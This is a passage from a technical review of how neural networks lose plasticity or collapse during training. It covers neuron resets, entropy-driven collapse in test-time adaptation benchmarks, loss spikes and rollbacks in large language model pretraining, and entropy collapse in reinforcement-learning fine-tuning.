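Other methods reset only selected neurons. ReDo, one of the methods in the survey, regularly compares each neuron's average output with the average for its layer. If a neuron falls below a threshold, ReDo gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset neuron has no effect on the network's output at first, but its outgoing weights receive gradients again and can grow. According to the survey, such targeted methods do much better than untargeted resets when plasticity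 loss is severe, but their ranking varies between benchmarks.

Plasticity injection goes further and restores the ability to learn without changing any prediction. It freezes the last part of the network, h, and adds two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised part:

prediction = h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x)

The copies cancel exactly at first, so performance doesn't drop. Only h₁ then trains, while h₂ stays frozen, which lets the network learn through fresh weights. This also makes injection a useful test for lost plasticity. If the agent improves substantially afterwards, lost plasticity was holding it back, and if it doesn't, the problem is probably elsewhere, such as in the data or the reward.

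### When training is enough

Sharpness is not always what prevents a network from recovering, and inactive neurons are the clearest example. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training example, small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient and curvature along those weights are both zero. Ordinary updates may never revive the neuron, even though the loss is flat around its weights. SAM does not help, because its uphill step uses the same zero gradient. Resetting the neuron works, and layer normalisation sometimes revives it by giving it a gradient again.

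Sharpness can also rise for reasons unrelated to the network's condition. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that add random noise of size σ to their chosen actions. The noise shrinks as an agent becomes more certain, and under some conditions the sharpness of its loss grows in proportion to 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.05 would then make the loss about 100 times sharper. The same small change in the intended action affects the loss far more because it is large compared with the noise. This sharpness comes from the objective, so moving the weights elsewhere would do little to reduce it while σ stays small.

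If neurons still respond and the training signal is sound, further training can repair much of the damage. Liu's networks recovered completely from memorising random labels once training included the usual techniques. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar recovery in agents that had made 100,000 updates on their first 2,000 experiences, which normally causes heavy overfitting. Adding data augmentation afterwards restored their plasticity without a reset. Both recoveries involved a change to the training procedure, because continuing as before could leave the network at a poor solution that already fitted its data.

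The learning curve on the repair task helps to tell these cases apart. If the training loss is already near zero but test accuracy is poor, as with Liu's networks under plain SGD, the remedy is a different loss function or noisier training. If the loss falls slowly, this suggests unequal curvatures or inactive neurons, and partial resets are worth trying. Only a loss that levels off at a high value suggests a trap, and researchers would still need to compare the sharpness there with the optimiser's stability threshold.

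All of these experiments used correct labels or real rewards to repair the damaged network. A damaged network that has to learn from its own predictions lacks that advantage.

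## Test-time adaptation benchmarks: why collapsed classifiers stay collapsed

A model that adapts at test time has no labels, so most methods train it on the entropy of its own predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Tent (Wang et al., 2021) updates the model after every batch to lower this entropy, but trains only the scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers. Lim and colleagues count about 53,000 of these parameters in a ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million weights, so 99.8% of the weights never change.

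### An objective that rewards collapse

If a model gives K classes the probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Prediction entropy is highest, at ln K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely, and it falls to zero when one class has a probability of 1. Lowering it reinforces the model's existing predictions, which helps if they are mostly right. But entropy is calculated without labels, so a model that predicts "cat" with complete confidence for every image has zero entropy, as does one that classifies every image correctly with complete confidence. The constant prediction can be easy to reach, because a large enough shift in a late layer outweighs the part of the signal that depends on the image.

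The gradient shows why such a model doesn't correct itself. With two classes, let p be the probability of the class that the model favours. The slope of the entropy with respect to that class's score is

−p(ln p + H)

This slope is negative whenever p is above ½, so gradient descent raises the score further, whatever the correct label is. Its magnitude is 0.178 at p = 0.7, peaks at 0.224 near p = 0.82, and falls to 0.007 at p = 0.999. If the true label contradicted the 0.999 prediction, the usual cross-entropy loss would have a slope of 0.999, about 145 times as large and in the opposite direction. A confidently wrong model therefore learns quickly from labels, while minimizing its own entropy barely changes it and makes it slightly more confident.

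### A flat trap with one weight

A small example shows that a model can collapse and stay collapsed without a sharp minimum. Suppose a classifier sorts images into two equally common classes, A and B. Its lead, the score for A minus the score for B, is 2 for every image of A and −2 for every image of B. Fog adds the same amount to every lead. Training can change only one number, which is also added to every lead. Let s be the sum of these two amounts.

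| Shift s | Answers | Average entropy | Size of gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All correct | 0.365 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1.7 | All correct | 0.398 | 0.007 | −0.087 |
| 3.4 | All A | 0.263 | 0.123 | −0.002 |
| 8 | All A | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The entropy has a low peak at s = 1.62. If the fog adds 1 to s, gradient descent with small steps returns s to 0, which undoes the damage. If the fog adds 1.7, s starts just past the peak and training increases s without limit, even though the model classified every image correctly at the start.

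The collapsed end has lower entropy than the correct solution and is also flatter. Entropy must rise by 0.033 to get over the hump from s = 0, but by 0.389 to get back from s = 8. Gradient noise can't reverse the run, because at s = 8 every image pushes s further up, whatever the batch, batch size or learning rate. There is also no minimum to overshoot, since entropy keeps falling towards zero as s grows.

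When the fog lifts, s drops from 8 to 6.3, but the model still answers A for everything. True labels would help, because at s = 8 they give a gradient of 0.499, about 65 times that of the entropy and in the direction of the correct solution.

A real network has many more ways to lower its entropy, including becoming confident and correct, so the example doesn't show how often collapse happens.

### The case for sharpness

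*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* attributes collapse to certain noisy images whose large gradients disrupt the model. Its experiments use ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. A ResNet-50 adapted with Tent remained stable on random noise of severity 3 but collapsed to predicting one class at severity 5. As the collapse began, the size of the gradient suddenly rose, then fell almost to zero.

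The paper's method, SAR, first skips images whose entropy is above a threshold, which removes some of those with large gradients. A direct limit on gradient size would be hard to set because gradient sizes vary so much between models and corruptions. SAR then applies SAM to the remaining images, to steer the model towards flat regions of the entropy surface. Finally, it keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original scales and shifts if this average becomes very small. Resetting the model because its training loss is extremely low makes sense only if collapse can produce such a low loss.

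SAR prevents many collapses. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) adapted a ResNet-50 to severe fog one image at a time, with 100 random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in every run and SAR in none. DeYO, a more recent method that also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, collapsed in 66% of runs.

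However, EATA did not collapse in any of the 100 runs either, and it was more accurate than SAR (46.2% against 33.2%). EATA also filters images, but instead of SAM it uses a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. Because SAR combines a filter, SAM and resets, its success doesn't show how much flatness contributes.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who had earlier developed SAR, tracked two properties of the network's features, the signals that the final layer turns into class scores. The first was redundancy, or how strongly the features are correlated with each other. The second was how far an average feature vector leans towards particular classes. Redundancy stayed level or fell when adaptation worked and rose sharply when the model collapsed. Under severe corruption, the lean towards particular classes grew faster from early in adaptation.

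Niu and colleagues' extended method, SAR², keeps SAM and also penalises both properties. It applies the penalties to a stored average for each class, since penalising individual images could push images of the same class apart. In one difficult setting, with continuous adaptation and a changing mix of classes, they report 21.9% higher accuracy than with SAR. Seeking flat regions evidently hadn't fully prevented collapse, and discouraging a preference for particular classes prevented much of what remained.

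SAM is better suited to preventing collapse than to reversing it, because it is designed to find flat regions and the collapsed region is already flat. In the one-weight example at s = 8, the nearby point where SAM computes its gradient is also on the collapsed side, and the gradient there still pushes s up.

### Bias that precedes adaptation

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that large gradients are an effect of collapse and that its cause is present before the first update. Image corruption moves the features of some classes across the network's fixed decision boundaries, so the model predicts certain classes far too often, an imbalance the paper calls prediction bias. Entropy minimisation then tightens the groups of images predicted to share a class, whether or not the predictions are correct. This moves misclassified images, and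 ambiguous ones with them, deeper into the over-predicted classes.

They compared predictions before and after entropy minimisation in four cases. Two used ImageNet-C, and the other two used a model trained to detect tumours in one hospital's tissue images and then applied to images from other hospitals. The table shows the share of predictions that went to the class that gained most from the bias, with its true share for comparison.

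| Images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

As in the one-weight example, training reduced a moderate bias at hospital 4 and drove a strong one to the extreme at hospital 5, where the adapted model no longer found any tumours. A plausible explanation for the fog result is that fog makes many scenes look like steam from a geyser.

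To test the rival explanation, the researchers calculated the gradient each image produced in the unadapted model. They ranked the images by gradient size and ran adaptation separately on different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was nearly the same for all parts. Leaving out the images with the largest gradients did not prevent collapse where it had occurred, and using them did no harm where adaptation had worked.

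This is good evidence against the idea that a few bad images start the collapse. It is less decisive about large gradients in general, because an image with a small gradient at first may produce a large one once the model has changed. The one-weight example shows how that could happen without unusual images. As s goes from 1.7 to 8, the gradient grows about 18-fold and then fades, which is the pattern reported in the SAR paper.

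Nielen and colleagues also offer a different reason why SAR's entropy filter works. Images with high entropy lie near a decision boundary, and a strong corruption pushes many of them across it into the wrong class. Removing these images lets the merged groups separate again.

Their own remedy, DSBR, divides each image's entropy by the number of classes times the recent share of predictions that went to the class predicted for that image. It uses neither filtering nor SAM. At hospital 5, where the model initially assigns 85% of images to one of two classes, an image assigned to the favoured class has a weight of 0.59 and an image assigned to the other class has a weight of 3.33. Tent fell to chance accuracy on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, while DSBR did so on none. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 reached 31.4% accuracy without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent,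 36.7% with SAR and 49.7% with DSBR.

An intervention that targets the bias and prevents collapse is stronger evidence than the four before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't show that a collapsed model can recover. If a model already assigns every image to one class, DSBR weights all images equally and becomes ordinary entropy minimisation with a smaller step. The method also assumes that the classes should be about equally common. When images of the same class arrived together, DeYO outperformed DSBR with a vision transformer, 62.4% to 56.2%.

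The tumour detectors suggest that a biased model can still largely tell the classes apart, even though its boundary is in the wrong place. Averaged over the hospital pairs, the unadapted ResNet's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on tumours and on normal tissue) was 87.4%, but it gave a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal image 97.0% of the time. After adaptation with Tent, the second figure was still 93.9%, including the pairs that collapsed.

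### Has anyone found the sharp minimum?

Lim and colleagues take their evidence for sharp minima from Keskar's large-batch networks, which were trained on labelled images. In their own experiments, they track accuracy and how heavily predictions concentrate on a few classes, neither of which measures curvature.

The gradient norm that motivates SAR doesn't measure curvature. Nielen and colleagues write that the loss surface becomes "locally steep" as a model drifts towards collapse, but they infer this from the gradients without computing the Hessian.

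The loss surface around a collapsed network may still be sharply curved. As confidence grows, the entropy becomes flat with respect to the network's outputs, but its curvature with respect to the weights also depends on the square of how strongly the weights affect those outputs. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) continued minimising entropy long after accuracy had collapsed and found that the trained weights kept growing in all layers. If this growth made the outputs more sensitive to the weights, the curvature could stay high even while the gradient vanished.

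Researchers could settle the question by measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue before, during and after collapse, which should be practical with only about 53,000 trainable parameters. To show that sharpness keeps the model collapsed, they would also have to move a collapsed model to a flatter point without changing the objective and see whether accuracy returns. Press and colleagues observed that the weights keep growing, which already counts against one version of the claim, that the collapsed model is at rest at a minimum.

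### Easier images do not bring it back

A collapsed model might recover by itself when the images become easier. We can check this using Hwang's experiments, because one set of runs went through all 15 corruptions in sequence and another restored the original weights before each corruption. The eleventh corruption, a change in brightness, is the easiest for every method. Each corruption had 50,000 images in random order, and the model processed them one at a time.

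| Method | Brightness, from original weights | Brightness, after ten other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 69.8% | 1.5% |
| DeYO | 73.2% | 1.8% |
| SAR | 72.0% | 6.3% |
| EATA | 69.4% | 54.1% |
| OriTTA | 72.8% | 63.1% |

Tent, DeYO and SAR had all fallen below 2% accuracy on the preceding fog images. Fifty thousand easy images then barely improved their accuracy, although the same method starting from the original weights classified about 70% of these images correctly. SAR's recovery rule did not restore its accuracy. EATA, which had reached 31.0% on fog, improved as soon as the images became easier. This fits the idea that a model can recover while its predictions are mostly sound, but not once they have degenerated.

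Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, calculates a fixed target for each class from the original network before any test images arrive. Instead of minimising entropy, it moves features towards the target of the class they appear to belong to. It can also reset the model, so its result is not an example of recovery by training alone.

### Resets on very long streams

Short benchmarks can miss collapse, so Press and colleagues built CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), in which one corruption of the ImageNet images gradually fades out while another fades in. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at 64 images each, and is ten times as long as the longest comparable test. They kept the difficulty constant within a run by choosing combinations of corruptions on which an unadapted ResNet-50 scores about 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard).

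A model counts as collapsed here if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. This definition covers more than models that predict one class for every input, but many of the failures were close to that. ETA, which is EATA without its penalty on changes to the weights, looked stable on the shorter test, with 43.8% accuracy. On CCC-Hard its accuracy was 0.23%, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

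Gradient updates caused the damage. A model that only recalculated the mean and spread of its signals for each batch scored 6.8% on CCC-Hard, while Tent, which does the same recalculation but adds gradient updates, scored 0.51%.

The proposed remedy, RDumb, runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 updates. It scored 9.6% on CCC-Hard and 49.3% on CCC-Easy, and had the best average of all the methods tested. RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates and then declining more slowly than it rose. In tests on separate corruptions, resetting every 125 updates gave 42.1% accuracy, every 1,000 gave 46.7% and every 2,000 gave 46.4%.

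PeTTA, the method from Hoang's study of recurring conditions, is designed to prevent collapse without resets. It monitors how far the model has moved from its original state and pulls it back more strongly as the distance grows. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it scored 6.0% on CCC-Hard, well above the unadapted model's 1.3%. When the same four corruptions were repeated over 20 cycles, its accuracy was stable but low, at 11.9% in the first cycle and 12.4% in the last, compared with 30.6% and 35.8% for ETA. But unlike PeTTA, ETA collapsed on CCC-Hard.

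Lim and colleagues reset a model when its predictions become too concentrated. They average the class scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities p̂ₖ and calculate

C = Σ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ

With 1,000 classes, C ranges from −6.9, when the averaged prediction is evenly spread, to 0, when it falls entirely on one class. Their method, ASR, resets the model when C rises above its own running average. It starts at the output and works backwards, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. For a ResNet-50 the share of layers it resets is

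share = 0.5 + 20 × (C − running average)

up to a maximum of 1. If C exceeds the average by 0.01, ASR resets the last 70% of the layers, and from 0.025 upwards it resets them all.

The table gives accuracy on CCC-Hard in these tests. ROID, one of the methods listed, repeatedly blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | No added resets | Full reset every 1,000 updates | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
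| ETA | 0.32% | 9.77% | 17.10% |
| EATA | 0.82% | 11.09% | 16.22% |
| ROID | 12.48% | 15.41% | 22.21% |
| PeTTA | 6.00% | 5.81% | 7.27% |

Fixed resets helped ETA and EATA a lot but did not help PeTTA, which had not collapsed. The results in the ASR column reflect more than resets, because ASR also pulls important weights towards an average of their earlier adapted values. In a separate test of the reset rules alone, ROID scored 11.8% without resets, 14.1% with fixed resets and 19.4% with ASR's. SAR's rule, which resets the model only when entropy is very low, reduced the score to 5.3%.

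The exact figures depend on the implementation. Press and colleagues measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA on CCC-Hard, about ten times the 0.82% in the table, although the two studies roughly agree on CCC-Easy. Small differences in settings may determine whether a model collapses.

### What a reset loses

A full reset removes useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim and colleagues compared ETA's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the others raised it by 4.3 points. Across all resets, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average. Resetting still improved accuracy over the whole run, because without resets ETA's accuracy was close to zero.

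With ASR, about 38% of the resets lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points. The model then needed 32 batches to recover, compared with 214 after RDumb's full resets. The 214 figure is too low, because models that had not recovered by the next reset were counted as having taken 1,000 batches.

Keeping part of the adapted network also helps when conditions recur. Over 20 visits to the same four corruptions, the accuracy of ROID with fixed resets repeatedly climbed to about 38%, but a reset about every third visit lowered it by roughly one to three points. With ASR, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the last.

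The choice of layers also matters. Lim and colleagues tested resetting the same share of layers every time, counting back from the output. Accuracy on CCC-Hard was 16.8% when they reset the last fifth of the layers, 20.8% when they reset the last half, and 16.0% when they reset all of them. Much of what the earlier layers had learned was evidently worth keeping, even when the model was close to collapse.

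In another test, lowering the threshold made ASR reset the model more often, including when it was adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. Resets can therefore help a model that isn't trapped, so a successful reset is weak evidence that the model was trapped.

Resetting is unusually easy in this setting because the original values of the 53,000 trainable parameters take up little memory and the rest of the network has not changed. Resetting a language model after weeks of training all its weights would discard much more progress.

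### From benchmarks to deployed systems

Researchers have the correct labels for a benchmark and can see when accuracy falls. The operator of a deployed classifier usually can't, and has to rely on signs such as concentrated predictions. These can mislead, because a classifier for a wildlife camera in a forest full of deer should predict "deer" most of the time. ASR allows for this by comparing the concentration with its recent average. OriTTA stores one image per class and regularly reclassifies these images. If more than a quarter of them receive the same label, it restores the original weights. This check depends less on what passes the camera, but the stored images are labelled with the model's own predictions, so some labels may be wrong from the start.

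Nielen and colleagues point out that an average over a whole run can also hide a failure, because a model may do well on several thousand images and then collapse on the last thousand. For their medical tests, they therefore set aside a fifth of the images to test the final model. The model's final state matters more than its earlier average to a hospital that keeps using the system.

CCC runs are long, but they reuse the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so each image appears about 150 times per run with different crops and corruptions. All classes are about equally common. The corruptions are artificial, whereas differences between hospital scanners are usually subtler and may coincide with changes in the mix of patients. The researchers also used labelled images to choose their settings. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, and Press and colleagues used held-out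 corruptions to choose the interval of 1,000 updates. A new deployment may not have comparable data for tuning.

These benchmarks also leave open whether a system should adapt at all. ASR's best result with a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard was 22.2%, far better than collapse but too low for most uses. In Press's tests, a vision transformer scored 22.0% on CCC-Hard without adaptation, and EATA lowered this to 8.6%. The transformer that Lim and colleagues used scored 14.8% without adaptation. A more robust model with fixed weights may therefore do as well as an adapting one, and it cannot collapse in this way.

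## Large language models: loss spikes, reinforcement-learning collapse and repair by fine-tuning

When the training of a large language model goes wrong, developers routinely return to an earlier checkpoint, even though this discards work done by hundreds of processors. Most of their reports concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The usual sign of trouble during pretraining is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss.

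### Restarting from before the spike

PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes during pretraining, according to *COPUS* (2026). *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that PaLM's developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, after which the spike did not return. Training on the skipped batches later did not cause a spike either, so the batches had done harm only in combination with the weights and optimiser state at the time.

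Meta trained OPT-175B in the same period. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint could let the run recover. Besides the loss, the team used two signs of healthy training to choose the restart point. The first was the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic and that the software lowers when gradients overflow. The second was the size of the final layer's activations, which had to shrink after the restart instead of growing without limit.

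The team also tried repairs that kept the run going. Resetting the loss scale helped after some divergences but not others. Training soon stalled when they switched from AdamW, a common version of Adam, to plain SGD, so they switched back. Early in training, limiting the gradient's size more strictly made the run more stable. The team published a logbook with the details. Hardware faults alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, so returning to a checkpoint was routine and not a sign that the model had collapsed.

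### Spikes that heal

Many spikes need no intervention. When Molybog and colleagues trained a model with 546 billion weights at Meta, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen updates. Like PaLM's developers, they skipped batches to deal with the remaining spikes. Their models with 7 and 30 billion weights had no such spikes.

Some teams now decide how to respond to a loss spike by its width. *K2-V2* (2025), on a 70-billion-weight model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that its developers left narrow spikes alone but rolled back automatically after wide ones, which had sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, makes the same distinction and reports that a wide spike can push benchmark results close to random guessing. When Ling's developers detect a spike, they skip the update, mix the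 skipped data into later batches, and lower the learning rate if the spike persists.

The university's next report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives an unusually full record of six models. It counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The table separates spikes in the final run from spikes on branches the developers discarded by returning to a checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 updates, the normal interval between checkpoints.

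| Weights | Updates | Spikes in final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
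| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The final runs contain 977 loss spikes, and after each one the loss came back down and training continued. Most spikes were brief. In the first phase of the largest model's training, half lasted four updates or fewer, and in one example the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single update.

The discarded branches include much worse cases. At update 84,114 of the same phase, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 updates. When the branch ended, 433 updates after the climb began, the loss had fallen a long way but was still above normal. It is unknown whether it would have returned to normal, or how good the model would have been if it had. The developers restarted from update 82,001, and the new run passed the same stretch without trouble.

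That question generally can't be answered from records of large runs, because rolling back usually takes less compute than waiting. Returning to the latest checkpoint lost at most 250 updates in this run, so it was the better choice even for a spike that would have passed in 500. The deepest rollback of the largest model discarded 2% of the first phase. Waiting could have wasted more training and might have done lasting damage, so a sensible team rolls back whether or not the model could recover on its own.

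Small models need less compute, so researchers can keep training them for longer after a loss spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss jumped and did not recover with continued training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately reproduced such instabilities in small models, one of which did not return to its earlier course after a spike. The researchers averaged the weights of three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the average, which avoided the spike. These cases are better evidence of lasting damage than any rollback, but they are not evidence of a sharp minimum. The second study attributes the spike to overshooting the best weights, and neither study supports its account with a measurement of sharpness.

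A model's performance can also collapse temporarily without a spike in the loss. After its main pretraining, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights was trained further on more carefully chosen data. At the checkpoint 20,000 updates into this stage, its score had dropped by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by about 15 on school mathematics, but the loss had not spiked. Ordinary training continued throughout, and by the next checkpoint both scores were higher than before the drop.

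### Bad data or a bad state?

Developers often find unusual data in the batches where loss spikes occur. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated thousands of times. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports many long repetitions in such batches. Removing documents that repeated a short phrase 32 or more times made spikes less frequent. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the developers reshuffled the data.

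The K2-Horizon models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights saw the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, yet one had 225 spikes in its final run and the other had 30. The models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the difference, but the data can't be the only cause of the spikes.

Replays also support this. The largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near update 199,555 of its first phase. The run resumed from the checkpoint at 199,500 ten times. Six attempts got as far as update 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next few updates. After a rollback to 196,000, the run got past this point. Further spikes followed, and near update 200,520 the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to 200,000 got it through. The problem was evidently present in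 the saved state by update 199,500, before the loss jumped, and retraining to the same point from an earlier checkpoint, along a slightly different path, avoided it.

PaLM's developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped data at the same time, so their success doesn't show which of the two helped. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested skipping in a model with 162 million weights. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than seven standard deviations above recent values, the researchers dropped the batch and restored the earlier optimiser state. This delayed the spikes but did not prevent them. The researchers conclude that the instability lies in the weights and the optimiser state rather than in individual batches.

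### Adam's running averages

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. If m is the first and v the second, the update is roughly

−η × m/√v

Both averages can go wrong.

When successive gradients are independent, they partly cancel in m, Adam's running average of gradients. If each gradient is +1 or −1 at random, the size of m is typically about 0.23 with the usual momentum of 0.9, so a weight moves by about a quarter of the learning rate η. If the gradients all have the same sign, m reaches 1 and the weight moves by the full η, more than four times as far. Molybog and colleagues argue that gradients across a whole layer can become correlated over time in this way, and that Adam then makes large updates almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss. They expect this mostly in deep models with large batches. The chemistry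 model fits this prediction poorly, since its spikes came earlier with smaller batches.

The other explanation concerns v and comes with direct measurements of curvature. Adam is stable only while the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after Adam's rescaling of each weight, stays below a threshold. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how v's slow response to changing gradients can push a run past that threshold. As training succeeds, gradients shrink and so does v. Dividing by a smaller √v makes the steps larger, so the preconditioned sharpness rises even if the landscape stays the same. Once it crosses the threshold, oscillations begin and the gradients grow. Larger gradients should raise v and shorten the steps, but v still consists mostly of old, small gradients, so it keeps falling for a while. The loss spikes until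 the new gradients are large enough to make v rise.

They first demonstrated this on a parabola with a curvature of 1. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 782, and v kept falling until step 845. They measured √v shrinking by 0.5% per step, which over those 63 steps would raise the preconditioned sharpness to about 37% above the threshold. Then v rose and the loss recovered. A parabola has only one basin and the same sharpness everywhere, so this kind of spike can occur without a sharp region or an escape from a basin.

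Bai and colleagues then tracked curvature in language models. Crossing the threshold alone did not raise the loss, because the oscillation at first affects only one direction while the loss keeps falling in others. The preconditioned curvature along the current gradient predicted spikes better. In a transformer with about 10 million weights, this curvature stayed above the threshold for several updates at each of seven spikes and at no other time. In a model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, it also exceeded the threshold at the spike they examined.

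A setting called β₂ controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes. At the default of 0.999, an old squared gradient loses half its influence in 693 updates; at 0.95, it does so in about 14. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer in both models. The chemistry team also prevented spikes by combining a low β₂ with a change in where the network normalises its signals. But Meta's 546-billion-weight model, OPT-175B and all the K2-Horizon models already used 0.95, and the largest of them had many spikes, so a slow average can only partly explain spikes at that scale. Bai and colleagues note that their method needs too much computing power for models much larger than 200 million weights, so nobody has checked the preconditioned sharpness where spikes matter most.

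A sudden change in training settings can produce the same mismatch. In the COPUS experiments, loss spikes often came just after an increase in batch size. The learning rate rose with the batch size, while v still reflected gradients from the smaller batch, so the steps were briefly too large. The loss recovered from all of these spikes within a few updates.

A high learning rate also lowers the stability threshold, and the timing of spikes in the K2 models fits this. The learning rate fell during training of the 70-billion-weight model, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The rate also fell for the smallest K2-Horizon model, which had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of its run. For the other K2-Horizon models, the rate stayed at its peak, and between 43% and 67% of their spikes came that early. Developers had little warning of individual spikes. In the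 largest model, the size of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten updates before it, when the spike may already have begun.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether loss spikes in large training runs are catapults, crossings of the stability boundary or escapes from a basin. The training record alone is not enough to tell; it is also necessary to test for a loss barrier between the weights before and after the spike.

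### Designing spikes out

Some teams try to make rollbacks unnecessary. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a complete pretraining run with no loss spikes, which its developers credit to smaller initial weights and extra normalisation scaled to the depth of the network. *SPAM* (2025) found sudden, very large gradients in models with 60 million to a billion weights and proposes a version of Adam that resets its momentum.

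Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is unrelated to the other K2 models, uses a clipping method called MuonClip. A transformer layer multiplies two sets of signals, the queries and the keys, to compute attention scores, which determine how much each token influences the others. These scores can explode if the weights that produce the queries and keys grow. MuonClip shrinks those weights when the scores get too large, and otherwise works like Muon, an alternative to Adam.

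*Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested MuonClip on small language models. At a deliberately high learning rate, all methods spiked near update 400, when the schedule raised the learning rate by 52% and doubled the batch size. Plain Muon recovered slowly and ended with a higher loss. MuonClip did better but kept oscillating. Clipping these weights therefore removes one source of instability and leaves others. The test is harsher than ordinary training, so it is weak evidence of how well the method worked for Kimi K2.

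These methods change the size of updates, signals or weights, and they could prevent spikes without flattening the loss landscape. The chemistry team also prevented spikes with the simplest alternative, a much lower learning rate, but training was slower and ended at a higher loss.

### Running out of answers to learn from

After pretraining, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This can end in entropy collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same answer every time and stops improving.

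*What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes reinforcement-learning collapse to a feedback loop. Rewarding a successful answer makes it more likely and the alternatives less likely. The model then produces fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of answers.

In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the training signal disappears as right answers become rare. The update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the average of its group, so a group whose answers all earn the same reward adds nothing to what the model learns. If the model samples 16 answers per group and each has a 0.1 probability of being right, 81% of groups contain at least one right answer. At a probability of 0.001, only 1.6% do.

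The landscape around such a model can be quite flat. If the model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, its expected reward is p, and the slope with respect to the score of the right answer is

p(1 − p)

The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001, where the curvature is also about 0.001. As with a collapsed classifier, training on the right answers would give a far larger gradient. Unlike the entropy of a classifier's predictions, the reward does favour the right answer, but the model is stuck because it hardly ever produces that answer.

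Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 before turning them into probabilities makes rare answers more likely. In this example, a temperature of 2 raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.031, and 39% of groups then contain a right answer. However, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a higher temperature only delayed the collapse, because entropy kept falling throughout training.

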